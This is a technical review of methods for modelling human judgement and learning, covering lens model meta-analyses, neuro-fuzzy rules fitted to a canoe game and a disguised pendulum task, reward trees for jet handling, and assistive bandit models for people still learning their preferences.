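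The form of the model also matters. Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping, a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right and their models 72%. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than either the officers or their models.

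People who cannot agree on what they want may also turn to equal weights. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, which critics argued would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and arrived at three criteria: how well a bullet stopped someone from shooting back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally and had ballistics experts score the bullets. The city council accepted the top-scoring bullet, which was better at stopping people than the one then in use and less likely to injure them. But the scores for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave harm about twice as much influence as stopping power. The choice of criteria had therefore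 settled part of the dispute, and there was no true outcome to check the weights against.

### Novices gain more than experts

Goldberg's data come from a single task. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the outcome, and models of their judgements correlated an estimated 0.64.

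This average makes the models look better than they are. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with outcomes that the researchers had generated from the cues. When a paper on an experiment did not report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which was reasonable given how researchers had built these tasks. But if C is zero and G is positive, the equation implies that the model will outperform any judge whose Rs is below 1. In the 48 field studies, people averaged 0.52 and their models 0.57.

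The difference between novices and experts is more striking.

| Judges | Tasks | Accuracy (r) | Match to best weights (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Useful remainder (C) | Average gain from using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Replacing novices with their models improved accuracy by 0.11 on average, whereas replacing experts improved it by almost nothing. A weighted sum missed more of the useful information in the experts' judgements than in the novices'. The experts were less accurate than the novices, but they worked on different and less predictable tasks, so this does not show that expertise is harmful. After adjusting for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant effect of expertise on accuracy or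 on G, but experts were more consistent. After similar adjustments, replacing experts with their models still improved accuracy less than replacing novices did.

*Novice* here means someone who was new to the task at the start of the study. Many of these people then practised, and the table uses results from their last block of trials. In the experiments that tracked learning, accuracy rose by 0.18 from an initial 0.41, over about 100 trials on average. Pooling the whole record would therefore mix early judgements with later ones, as with the music listener in Giles and Chan's example. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them only the outcome after each judgement helped.

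*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have distorted comparisons between groups, including novices and experts. That comparison was also made across different studies, and few tasks involved experts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

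### Judging the judge without an answer key

The two judges in the worked example have different G values, 0.8 and 0.1, but the same Rs of 0.7, so someone who had only their ratings would find that the regression fits both equally well. This is a serious problem for the suicide prevention centre, which wanted a model because it had no reliable outcomes to check against.

Goldberg looked for ways to identify good judges without using the diagnoses. A clinician's Rs was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the group's average rating was more informative. Models of clinicians close to the average did about as well as the average itself, while models of those far from it did either much better or much worse. Choosing a typical clinician therefore avoids a much worse model, but gives up the chance of finding the best one.

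Confidence is not a reliable sign either, according to Kahneman and Klein. Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgement for much of his career, and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and clear, rapid feedback to learn them. Firefighting usually meets these conditions, while long-term political forecasting does not, because the events are too hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions whose experienced members perform poorly, and it includes clinical psychologists. Skill can also vary within a profession or a single person, so a therapist who reads a patient's mood well during a session may be poor at predicting how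 the patient will be in five years.

In the equation, an environment with valid cues usually has a high Re, and practice with good feedback should raise G. These conditions also help experts notice cues that nobody has recorded. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. A regression on the usual chart data would have left these cues out and might well have done worse than the nurses. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages fit this explanation. In tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, C was 0.13 and the model's advantage was 0.05. When researchers supplied the cues, C was 0.03 and the advantage was 0.10.

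Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. A model of his judgements would have scored well against the hospital's records. The error would have shown up only among patients he had picked out but not touched.

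## Neuro-fuzzy rules fitted to players learning a speed-and-accuracy game

The weighted sums that Goldberg fitted to clinicians' ratings give each test score the same weight for every patient, so they cannot represent advice such as "wait until you are sure, unless time is running out", where the importance of one cue depends on another. Fuzzy rules can represent this kind of dependence. In *A Neuro-Fuzzy Model of Time-Varying Decision Boundaries*, Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) used a neuro-fuzzy system, which arranges fuzzy rules as a neural network so that a program can adjust them to fit data. They studied people learning a computer game and compared the rules fitted to their early and late play.

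### The canoe game

A canoe appears in the middle of the screen and moves left or right every half second. The player must judge which way it will eventually go and press a key for that direction. On easy trials, each move is in the correct direction with probability 0.65. A right answer wins 20 coins, and a wrong one loses 20 coins and is followed by a three-second wait. On hard trials, the probability is 0.51, the player wins or loses one coin, and there is no wait. A cue at the start shows which kind of trial it is. The standard version had 40 one-minute blocks, and the researchers paid players according to their performance.

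Because the blocks have a fixed length, time spent on one trial leaves less for the others, so it is better to guess quickly on hard trials. Suppose a player always answers when the canoe is five steps from the middle. If p is the probability of a step in the correct direction and q = 1 − p, the canoe is then on the correct side with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)⁵). On easy trials this is 96%, and the canoe takes 7.6 seconds on average to get there. On hard trials it is 55%, after 12.5 seconds. Answering a hard trial after the first step takes half a second and is right 51% of the time. Waiting the extra 12 seconds gains less than a tenth of a coin on average and delays the next easy trial, which is worth about 18 coins to this player.

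The canoe's distance from the middle when the player answers shows how much evidence the player wanted. Psychologists call this amount the decision boundary. In most experiments they have to infer it from response times, but here they can see it on the screen. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Khodadadi and his co-authors found that boundaries that change during a trial fitted the players much better than constant ones. Most players' boundaries already changed within trials in the first blocks, so practice could not fully explain the changes.

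Khodadadi and colleagues conjectured that players start with two rules of thumb. Mistakes are heavily penalized, so a player should not answer until the canoe is far enough from the middle. Time is limited, so the player should not spend too long on one trial. The rules don't specify the exact distance or time.

### From words to a decision

A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a word fits a number. The researchers used bell-shaped curves:

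m(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where μ is the value that the word fits best and σ sets how quickly the fit declines on either side. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, but its worked figures require it.) If "medium" is centred on 5 seconds with σ = 2, then 1.5 seconds is medium to degree 0.22. In the same example it is short to degree 0.76. These degrees are not probabilities. The elapsed time is known exactly, and only the fit of the word is in question.

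With three words for time and three for distance, there are nine possible conditions. One set of rules in the paper produces boundaries similar to those of some players:

| Distance from the middle | Time is short | Time is medium | Time is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Medium | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Small | Continue | Continue | Continue |

"Stop" means stop watching and answer. To find how strongly a rule applies, the model multiplies the degrees of its two conditions. If the distance is medium to degree 0.76 and the time is short to degree 0.76, the rule for that pair applies with strength 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. The output is then an average of the rules' conclusions, weighted by strength:

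O = Σ yⱼcⱼ / Σ yⱼ,

where yⱼ is the strength of rule j, and cⱼ is 1 if the rule ends in "stop" and 0 if it ends in "continue".

Suppose that the distance is medium to degree 0.8 and large to degree 0.2. Early in the trial, when the time is short to degree 1, only the rule for large distances favours stopping, so the output is 0.2. Later, when the time is medium to degree 0.3 and long to degree 0.7, the rule for medium distance and long time adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the output rises to 0.76. If the player answers once the output passes 0.5, the same canoe position leads to an answer later in the trial but not early on. The rules thus produce a boundary that falls with time, although no single rule specifies one.

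The network carries out this calculation in four layers. The first has six units, one for each word, and each computes a membership function. The second has one unit per rule, which multiplies the membership degrees. The third computes the two sums in the formula, and the fourth divides one by the other. Each membership function has a centre and a width, so fitting all six means adjusting only 12 numbers.

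Khodadadi and colleagues treat the output as proportional to the chance that the player answers at that moment. This suits inconsistent people better than a sharp boundary, which gives a player's whole record a probability of zero if the player even once lets the canoe cross the line without answering. The fuzzy model makes such a lapse unlikely but not impossible. In the earlier analysis, the researchers had avoided zero probabilities by ignoring the canoe's path and fitting only the time and position of each answer.

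### Extracting rules from the record

To fit the model, the researchers took two moments from each trial, the moment when the player answered and a random earlier moment when the player was still waiting. If they had used every waiting moment, these would have far outnumbered the answers and pushed the model towards never answering. With equal numbers of each, the output shows in which situations a player was more ready to answer, but it overstates how often the player answered at any given instant. The data also omit whether the answer was right, so a hasty guess counts as much as a well-judged answer.

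The researchers in the canoe study derived the rules using Wang and Mendel's procedure from *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples* (1992). They rescaled times and distances from 0 to 1 and spaced the membership functions evenly over that range. They then turned each recorded moment into a rule by replacing each number with the word that fit it best. In the paper's example, a player answered at time 0.2 and distance 0.4. The time is short to degree 0.75 and medium to degree 0.25, and the distance is small to degree 0.04 and medium to degree 0.96, so the rule is "IF time is short AND position is medium THEN stop".

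This gives one rule for each recorded moment, and many contradict one another. To settle conflicts, the procedure calculates each rule's certainty by multiplying the degrees of its parts. Here that is 0.75 × 0.96 × 1 = 0.72, where the 1 reflects that the player definitely answered. Among rules with the same condition, the procedure keeps the one with the highest certainty.

The evenly spaced membership functions fit poorly at first, so the final step adjusts their centres and widths by gradient descent. The program computes a penalty for each recorded moment. If the player answered, the penalty is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.3 for an output of 0.1. The program then calculates how a slight change to each centre or width would affect the total penalty, adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats.

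This step does not change the rules' conclusions. The best-known neuro-fuzzy system, ANFIS, which Jyh-Shing Roger Jang introduced in 1993, adjusts them too. Its rules usually end in a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a fixed decision, and it alternates between fitting these weights by regression and adjusting the membership functions by gradient descent. In the canoe model, a rule that wrongly concludes "stop" keeps that conclusion. Gradient descent can reduce the rule's influence only by changing the membership functions of its words, which affects every other rule that uses the same words.

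### One typical mistake beats nine correct choices

The certainty of a rule measures how well the words fit the situation, not how well the person played. Suppose a beginner answers far too early in a situation where both words fit to degree 0.9, which produces a rule with a certainty of 0.81. Later the player waits correctly on nine occasions where both words fit to degree 0.8. Each of those occasions produces a rule with a certainty of only 0.64, so the method keeps the rule from the mistake and discards the nine correct ones.

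Wang and Mendel's procedure keeps a single example. If a person is wrong 30% of the time, and equally often in typical and borderline situations, that example has a 30% chance of being wrong. A longer record gives the procedure a more typical example but doesn't change that chance. Pruned decision trees, like those Zalar built from his pole-balancing records, can take a majority vote instead, so a longer record removes more of the random mistakes.

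Picking the most typical example can still make sense. A careful person may be reliable in clear situations and hesitate only in borderline ones, where neither "medium" nor "large" fits well. In that case, the examples with high certainty are better. Keeping one example also does less harm than a vote if the person is usually wrong, because the resulting rule is wrong only as often as the person is.

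In the canoe data, rules can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. A player who answers when the distance is medium must first have watched the canoe pass through smaller distances, and may have waited at medium ones too. Because the waiting moments are drawn at random, a second draw might make a different example the most typical and so reverse a rule.

A simple remedy is to add up the certainties on each side. In the example, this gives 9 × 0.64 = 5.76 for waiting and 0.81 for answering. Like any vote, this weighted vote fails when the person makes the same mistake repeatedly. Another remedy is to multiply each certainty by a score for the quality of the example. If an expert scored the early mistake 0.5 and the later choices 1, the mistake's certainty would fall from 0.81 to 0.41, and it would lose to the later choices at 0.64. Wang and Mendel also combine the generated rules with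 rules that experts have stated in words, which can cover situations where the examples are poor. The last two remedies require someone who already knows what good play looks like.

### What practice changed

Because of technical problems, the researchers recorded the canoe's full path for only two players, both in a longer version with three sessions. Khodadadi and colleagues fitted the model separately to blocks 1–20 and 81–100.

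The two players differed sharply from the start. Under player 1's rules, the player waited only when the time was short and the distance was small, while player 2 had four rules that ended in "continue". Each player's overall pattern in the late blocks resembled their early one. Player 1's rules did not change, but "short" came to cover a smaller range of times and "medium" a larger one. Other things being equal, this change would make the player answer sooner.

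Khodadadi and colleagues conclude that, at least for these two players, the initial rules of thumb had a large effect on later play. But an impatient person may be impatient in every session, whatever rules they began with. The early record also covers twenty minutes of play, so it cannot show what the players did before they had any experience. Two people are too few to tell how common the pattern is, and the researchers say they are demonstrating the method, not drawing conclusions about the data.

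The finding that player 1's words changed while the rules stayed the same also depends on how the model describes behaviour. "Wait only while the time is short", with a narrower meaning of "short", leads to the same behaviour as "wait only while the time is very short" with the old meanings. We cannot tell from the choices alone which the player had in mind. The procedure extracts the rules first and then tunes the words, so changes too small to alter a rule will appear as changes in the meaning of a word.

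The other 26 players took part in a single session. Khodadadi and colleagues compared the seven fastest players in the first 20 blocks, who let the canoe travel least before answering, with the six slowest, who let it travel furthest. The rules described each variable with five words instead of three. For a small time and a medium distance, the extracted rule was "stop" for all seven fast players but only one of the six slow players.

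By the last 20 blocks, the slow players seemed to have become faster and the fast players slower, although neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.29 and p = 0.18). One would expect this even if nobody had learned anything, because the researchers chose the most extreme players based on their first 20 blocks. Some of those players were extreme partly by chance, so their later results would tend to move back towards the average.

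### Using results to correct the rules

A system can correct a beginner's rules if it also knows how each trial turned out. Khodadadi and colleagues sketch a version of their model that starts with rules of thumb and adjusts the conclusions after every trial, so that a conclusion can take any value between "continue" and "stop". The adjustment depends on

r − ρ · d,

where r is the number of coins won, d is the time the trial took, and ρ is the average number of coins earned per unit of time. If a player earns one coin per second on average, winning a single coin after 12 seconds counts as a loss of 11. Several rules may have been active during the trial, so the model keeps a fading memory of how strongly each one applied and shares out the credit or blame accordingly.

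In a simulation without the difficulty cue, this raised the average reward rate from about −0.2 to 0.6, compared with a best possible rate of about 0.9. It took about 3,000 trials, with learning slowed down because the rewards were noisy. A person would have to finish a trial every 0.8 seconds to play that many in 40 minutes. The researchers did not compare the simulation with how people learn.

Hostetter, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Readable Neuro-Fuzzy Networks from Frequent Yet Discernible Patterns in Reward-Based Environments*, avoid the conflict step. They use Wang and Mendel's procedure only to find the rules' conditions. Each rule's conclusion starts at zero, and gradient descent fits it to all the data, so no single example determines it. In pole balancing and two other control tasks, their training data came from a neural network that was still learning the task. The rules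 performed about as well as neural networks trained on the same data.

They then tested the method on a web-based tutor that teaches probability. The tutor decides whether a student should solve the next problem alone, study a worked example, or solve the problem together with the tutor. The system learned from the records of 2,421 students, collected over 14 semesters. For each student, the reward was based on the improvement between a test before the course and one after it:

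(score after − score before) / √(1 − score before),

with 1 as the maximum score. Dividing by the square root gives more credit for the same improvement to students who started with a high score and had less room to improve. The test results let the system learn which decisions had worked, even if the tutor had made many bad ones in the past.

The tutor has 142 measurements of each student, and an earlier version of the method put all of them into every rule. The new version keeps conditions that often apply and that help to tell the rules apart, which shortened the average rule to about 10 conditions. One rule describes a student who has had few hints, is doing about average on the current problem, and often answers questions on De Morgan's law correctly. Such a rule is easy to read, but there were still about 287 rules, so it was hard to predict what the tutor would do from reading them.

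The researchers randomly assigned 225 students to four versions of the tutor and analysed the 173 who finished and had scored below perfect on the first test. The versions did not differ significantly in how much students learned. Students whose tutor used the shortened rules finished about 38 minutes sooner than those whose tutor used a neural network. The system had not learned to reduce completion time, so other researchers would need to repeat this result before relying on it.

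Player 1 raises a different problem, because the canoe model fixes the rules before it adjusts the words. Hostetter and Chi (2025) argue in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* that this order can commit a system to a poor set of rules too early. Their method turns the links between words and rules into adjustable weights, so gradient descent can change both together. It also adds a new word when no existing word fits a situation well enough. They trained such systems by trial and error to play scenarios from the video game *Doom*. The method makes it easier to replace a bad early rule, but an analyst studying a learner would still not know whether the person had changed a rule or the meaning of a word.

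### Rules learned from comparisons

Researchers can also learn readable rules from judgements about which of two attempts is better. Bewley and Lecue (2021) introduced the reward tree for this purpose in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. It is a decision tree whose leaves hold rewards instead of actions. They tested it on four standard control problems, using comparisons from both people and simulated judges.

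Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) applied the method to fast jets in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*. Experienced pilots recognise good handling when they see it but often cannot explain what makes it good. But collecting enough comparisons from pilots would have been expensive, so the researchers wrote formulas for good flying and used them to choose between pairs of simulated flights. The tasks were to follow another aircraft, chase one that flew erratically, and approach a runway.

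A Bradley-Terry fit first gives each whole flight a score. The program then divides the moments of all the flights into groups using simple questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The reward for a group is the average score of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time each spends there. At each step the program adds the question that results in the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons, and at the end it prunes questions that contribute little. An agent learns to fly for the highest reward, and its new flights are used for further comparisons, up to 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights.

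The researchers compared these agents with agents trained directly on the true formula, where a score of 0 means equally good performance and 1 means no better than random flying. Reward trees had median scores of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 on the three tasks, while neural networks did somewhat better with 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. Performance did not drop much until the simulated judges chose the worse flight in more than about 20% of comparisons. It also held up well when the judges made the systematic error of giving too little weight to the early part of a flight.

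Each leaf of a reward tree averages over all the flights that reach it, so one typical example does not overrule the rest. A leaf with few examples is still vulnerable to error. In one tree for the chasing task, a leaf contained a single moment from one flight. Because that flight was good overall, the tree gave a high reward for being far from the other aircraft at that moment. The tree records which flights contributed to each leaf, so the researchers could trace the error to its source. They could also confirm that the tree was right to give a very low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered the leaf for low flight and one that had reached the neighbouring leaf, the judge had preferred the flight that stayed higher.

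Bewley and Lecue's original method extended the existing tree whenever new comparisons arrived. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early rules, so they regrew the tree from scratch after each flight. This was enough because the simulated judges applied the same formula throughout. If the judge were a trainee instructor whose standards were still changing, the new tree would still give early comparisons as much weight as later ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert to find biases and inconsistencies. Separate trees for one person's early and late comparisons could similarly show whether that person's standards had changed.

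## Fifty people stabilising a system they do not understand

Khodadadi and colleagues chose a bell shape for their membership functions before fitting them to any player, whereas Horváth, Sudár and Csapó (2026), in *Interpretable modeling of human decision-making from user interactions*, derived the shape from the data. They tested their method on fifty volunteers doing a version of Bratko's pole-balancing exercise in which nothing on the screen moved.

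### A pendulum in disguise

Each volunteer saw a point on a line, with an arrow showing its speed and direction. Nobody told the volunteers that the point was the tip of an upright pendulum, and the screen showed neither the pole nor the cart underneath. They typed a number, clicked one of two arrows to choose a direction, and saw the point jump to where it would be three simulated time steps later. The researchers left out animation so that people would have to reason about the task instead of relying on reflexes.

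A step succeeded if the point ended between two white lines, 25 degrees either side of the centre. Volunteers had up to ten attempts at each step. A round required ten successful steps in a row, and the session ended after three successful rounds or 20 minutes. The instructions compared the point to a ball that must not roll off a mountain ridge, which is a fair description of an unstable system. But they also described the number volunteers typed as a speed, when it was a force. If this misled many volunteers in the same way, their mistakes would be systematic.

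Poonawala, in *The Simple Pendulum*, gives the equation of motion for a pendulum whose angle θ is zero when it stands upright. Without friction it is

θ̈ = (g / l) · sin θ + u / (m · l²),

where θ̈ is the angular acceleration, g is gravity, l is the length (1 metre in the study), m is the mass (5 kilograms) and u is the turning force that the person applies. The gravity term has the same sign as the tilt, so any tilt grows. Horváth and colleagues print this term with a minus sign. As the lecture notes by Tedrake (2009), also called *The Simple Pendulum*, show, the minus sign belongs to an angle measured from the hanging position, where a pendulum comes to rest by itself. This may only be a misprint, but if the simulation used the printed equation, the task was much easier than the description suggests.

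The system is symmetric with either sign, because reversing the signs of θ and u reverses every term and the equation still holds. The correct response to a state on the left is therefore the mirror image of the correct response to the matching state on the right.

### From a table of forces to rules

The researchers first sorted the typed forces into a table of 19 angles by 19 velocities. Each of the 361 cells holds one number, so they had to combine everyone's responses to roughly the same state. Horváth and colleagues call this "binning" and do not say how they combined the responses, though an average is the obvious choice.

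They then simplified the table with singular value decomposition. A smaller table shows how this works. Positive numbers are pushes to the left.

| Position | Moving left | Still | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Centre | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The decomposition writes a table as a sum of simpler tables, called components, each of which is one column multiplied by one row. This table has two components. Multiplying the column (−2, 0, 2) by the row (1, 1, 1) gives the part of the force that depends on position, and multiplying the column (1, 1, 1) by the row (−1, 0, 1) gives the part that depends on velocity. The components are ordered from largest to smallest, so an analyst who drops the last ones loses as little as possible. Here the first component accounts for 80% of the variation and the second for the rest.

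These columns contain negative numbers, so they cannot serve as membership functions. The next step mixes them into new columns whose values lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1 at every position, and peak as close to 1 as possible. In the example, mixing (−2, 0, 2) with (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), which an analyst could label "left" and "right". Velocity is treated the same way. Two words for position and two for velocity make four rules, such as "if the point is on the right and moving right, push left with a force of 3". These rules reproduce all nine cells when combined in the same way as those of the canoe model.

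A second decomposition takes the forces sorted by size and groups them into small, moderate and large. The method extends the TS fuzzy model transformation, an existing technique from control engineering. *Fuzzy model-based analysis of user feedback for product development insights* (Sudár, Berki and Horváth, 2025) had adapted the technique to help software developers understand their users. Its stated goal was to give developers interpretable insights rather than a highly accurate approximation.

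### What the rules tell people to do

The smallest model of the fifty volunteers kept two components. Each variable also needed a third membership function so that the values add up to 1, which gives nine combinations. Horváth and colleagues list rules for eight of them. The signs show the direction of the force.

| Position | Moving left faster than 35°/s | Between 30°/s left and 10°/s right | Moving right at about 20°/s |
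|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10° left of centre | Large, negative | Small, negative | Large, positive |
| Close to the centre | No rule | Large, negative | Small, positive |
| More than 30° to the right | Moderate, negative | Moderate, negative | Large, positive |

One rule is that people apply a small force if the point is slightly left of the centre and moving slowly. Another is that they apply a large force if it is slightly left and moving left fast. Some rules conflict. When the point is 1 degree left of the centre and nearly still, one rule gives a small force and another a large one. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts may occur and that the method has no step yet for resolving them. They never used the rules to control the pendulum.

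If they had, the bottom row would probably have caused trouble. An upright pendulum that leans more than 30 degrees to the right needs a push to the left in all three columns. Even if it is moving left at 50 degrees per second, the fastest speed in the study, it will stop just outside the white line and fall back. The rules in the bottom row push in opposite directions, so whichever direction is positive, at least one of them pushes the point further out. Throughout the table, the sign depends only on the velocity, possibly because people tried to brake whatever movement the arrow showed, even when the point was moving back towards the centre.

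For comparison, the researchers calculated a reference controller directly from the pendulum's equations. It has four rules, and its membership functions are symmetric, as in the small example, while the human rules are asymmetric. Horváth and colleagues summarise the human rules by saying that people apply a large force when the point is to the left and moving fast, but a moderate force when it is to the right. In the listed rules, however, "left" means within 10 degrees of the centre and "right" means beyond 30 degrees, so these states are not mirror images. No rule covers points far to the left. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore has to come from the underlying numbers. The researchers report that, in those numbers, people used more force on fast deviations to the left than on matching ones to the right.

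The reference controller treats both sides alike, so Horváth and colleagues attribute the difference to the people and not to the pendulum. They suggest it may come from pseudoneglect, a slight tendency of healthy people to pay more attention to the left, or from handedness, which they did not record. The interface is another possible cause, because people who used only the keyboard pressed Tab once to select one direction and twice to select the other. The line could also be vertical, and an attention bias towards the left would not explain a difference between up and down.

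### A close fit to what people did

The model with two components reproduced the table with an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the numbers. The models with three and four components reached 0.993 and 0.995. In a table of pure noise of the same size, two components would account for only about a third of the variation, so the result supports the researchers' claim that people's responses followed a pattern.

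But R² would be just as high if the pattern were wrong. If every force in the table had the opposite sign, the decomposition would produce the same components with their signs reversed, and R² would still be 0.98, although every correct push would go the wrong way. R² measures fidelity, or how closely a model matches what people did. Measuring competence would require running the rules in the simulator and counting how often the point stayed between the white lines.

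R² has limits even as a measure of fidelity. Horváth and colleagues calculated it on the same table they used to fit the model, so adding components could only raise it. They also checked that the main membership functions reappeared when they kept more components, but on the same data. Fitting the model to half the volunteers and predicting the responses of the other half would be a stronger test. R² also describes the numerical model before the researchers turned its output into words such as "large" and rounded its membership functions into ranges. Nobody has measured how well the eight verbal rules match the volunteers' behaviour.

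Horváth and colleagues offer the rules mainly as a way to diagnose human error. They propose using the rules to find states where people make mistakes, train people for those states, improve interfaces, and compare human decisions with those of an optimised controller. For these purposes, a model should reproduce people's mistakes, as with the models of novices that Morales and Pain built for educational software.

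### Blind spots

The researchers also mapped how hard each state was, mostly by counting how many attempts people needed. Near the centre, people usually needed one or two, and often succeeded with a small force or none, because an upright pendulum tips slowly at first. In other states they needed more than seven. In what the researchers call blind spots, people consistently used all ten attempts without finding a force that worked. Some blind spots were next to easy states, so a small change in angle or velocity could make people much less successful.

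The physics probably did not cause the failures. Tedrake explains that a controller with enough turning force can stabilise a simple pendulum in many ways, and that the problem becomes difficult only when the force is limited. The reference controller also handled the outer states where people struggled.

The researchers support their map of difficulty with a second map, which they call an error rate, but according to its caption it shows the size of the forces that people typed. Large forces are not necessarily errors, because holding the pendulum still takes about 4 newton-metres at 5 degrees and about 31 at 40 degrees. The second map may therefore partly show that people correctly pushed harder at greater tilts, so the number of attempts is better evidence of failure.

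People still typed forces in the blind spots, so the table can contain numbers for these states. A rule learned there would encode the typical failed guess. As with the majority votes over Zalar's recordings, collecting more responses makes such a rule more stable without making it correct. The rule's wording also would not show that everyone who followed it failed.

Averaging can give the wrong force even for a state that people eventually solved. Suppose a state needs a force of 30 and someone tries 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and finally 30. The average is 17.5, which fails. Someone who wanted a working controller could keep only the successful attempts, since the simulator shows which ones ended between the white lines. A blind spot would then appear as a gap in the table instead of a rule that looks reliable. The failed attempts would still be useful for learning how the pendulum responds to each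 force, as a novice's wrong pushes were in Suc and Bratko's approach.

### One table for fifty people

Averaging across volunteers also hides their differences. If half of them type 5 in some state and the other half type 45, the average is 25, which may be a "moderate" force that nobody used. If half push left and half push right, each with a force of 20, the average is zero. Someone reading the table would then think that people saw no need to act, when they disagreed about the direction. R² cannot detect this disagreement because averaging removes it before the decomposition starts.

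Individual habits disappear in the same way. An asymmetry in the table could come from a slight bias that everyone shares or from a strong bias in a few people, and an interface designer would respond differently to each. The sample was also uneven, since 40 of the 50 volunteers were from Generation Z and 36 were men. Horváth and colleagues recommend larger and more balanced samples, separate analyses for left- and right-handed people, and mirrored versions of the task. They also suggest extracting rules for individual users to adapt an interface to them.

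That would take more data than one session provides. Someone who completes three rounds without a failed step makes 30 successful responses, too few to fill 361 cells. At that rate, even pooling all fifty people's data would give an average of only about four responses per cell. A coarser table would help, but it could blur the sharp boundaries between easy states and blind spots.

The table also leaves out time. The volunteers had up to 20 minutes to learn what a force of 10 would do, so most of them may have already stopped making some of the mistakes in the pooled rules. Separate tables for the first and last ten minutes, each combining all fifty people, would show which mistakes still needed training.

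## Inferring the goals of someone who is still learning

Someone who joins a film service without knowing which genres they like might try comedies, westerns and documentaries, and a few months later watch mostly thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a viewer like this to introduce the difficulty that a recommender sees what someone chose but not how much they enjoyed it. Only the viewer knows whether a film was a good choice, whereas in the pendulum study a simulator could check whether a force had worked.

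Standard inverse reinforcement learning would count the early comedies as evidence that the viewer likes comedies. A system that models the learning process can avoid this mistake, and in some cases it can infer more from a learner than from an expert.

### Helping someone who learns by trying

The simplest model of someone who is still learning is the multi-armed bandit. The person repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward, and learns about an option only by choosing it. Regret is the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. If thrillers are worth 0.8 to a viewer and comedies 0.5, watching ten comedies adds 3 to the regret.

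*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot to this model. In each round the person requests an option, the robot either carries out the request or substitutes another option, and only the person sees the reward.

If the person knows what they want and errs at random, the robot can choose whatever they have requested most often so far, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the two work together. If the person is still learning, the same strategy can go permanently wrong. For example, a viewer might always request the genre with the best average so far, and the first thriller they see might happen to be a bad one. They request comedies from then on, the robot supplies them, and the viewer never sees another thriller.

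The robot can prevent this by overriding the person now and then. It retries every option at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows the most frequent request. Chan and colleagues proved that the share of rounds spent on worse options then shrinks towards zero, provided the person's most frequent request is the option with the best average so far.

People who learn well on their own are not necessarily the easiest to help. Chan and colleagues considered a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for tasks where each choice either pays off or doesn't. The person repeats an option that has just paid off and otherwise switches to another at random. This works poorly for a person acting alone, who abandons even the best option whenever it fails. But when the person asks a robot to make the choices, the robot can infer the last reward from each request. The person asks for the same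 option again if it paid off and a different one if it didn't, so the robot can play as well as if it had seen every reward itself.

Simulations with four options and 50 rounds supported this. With a robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The table gives the change in total reward when a trained robot assisted each simulated person.

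| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained for this kind of learner | Robot assumes the person already knows what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favouring options they are still unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
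| Near-optimal exploration | −0.71 | −1.50 |

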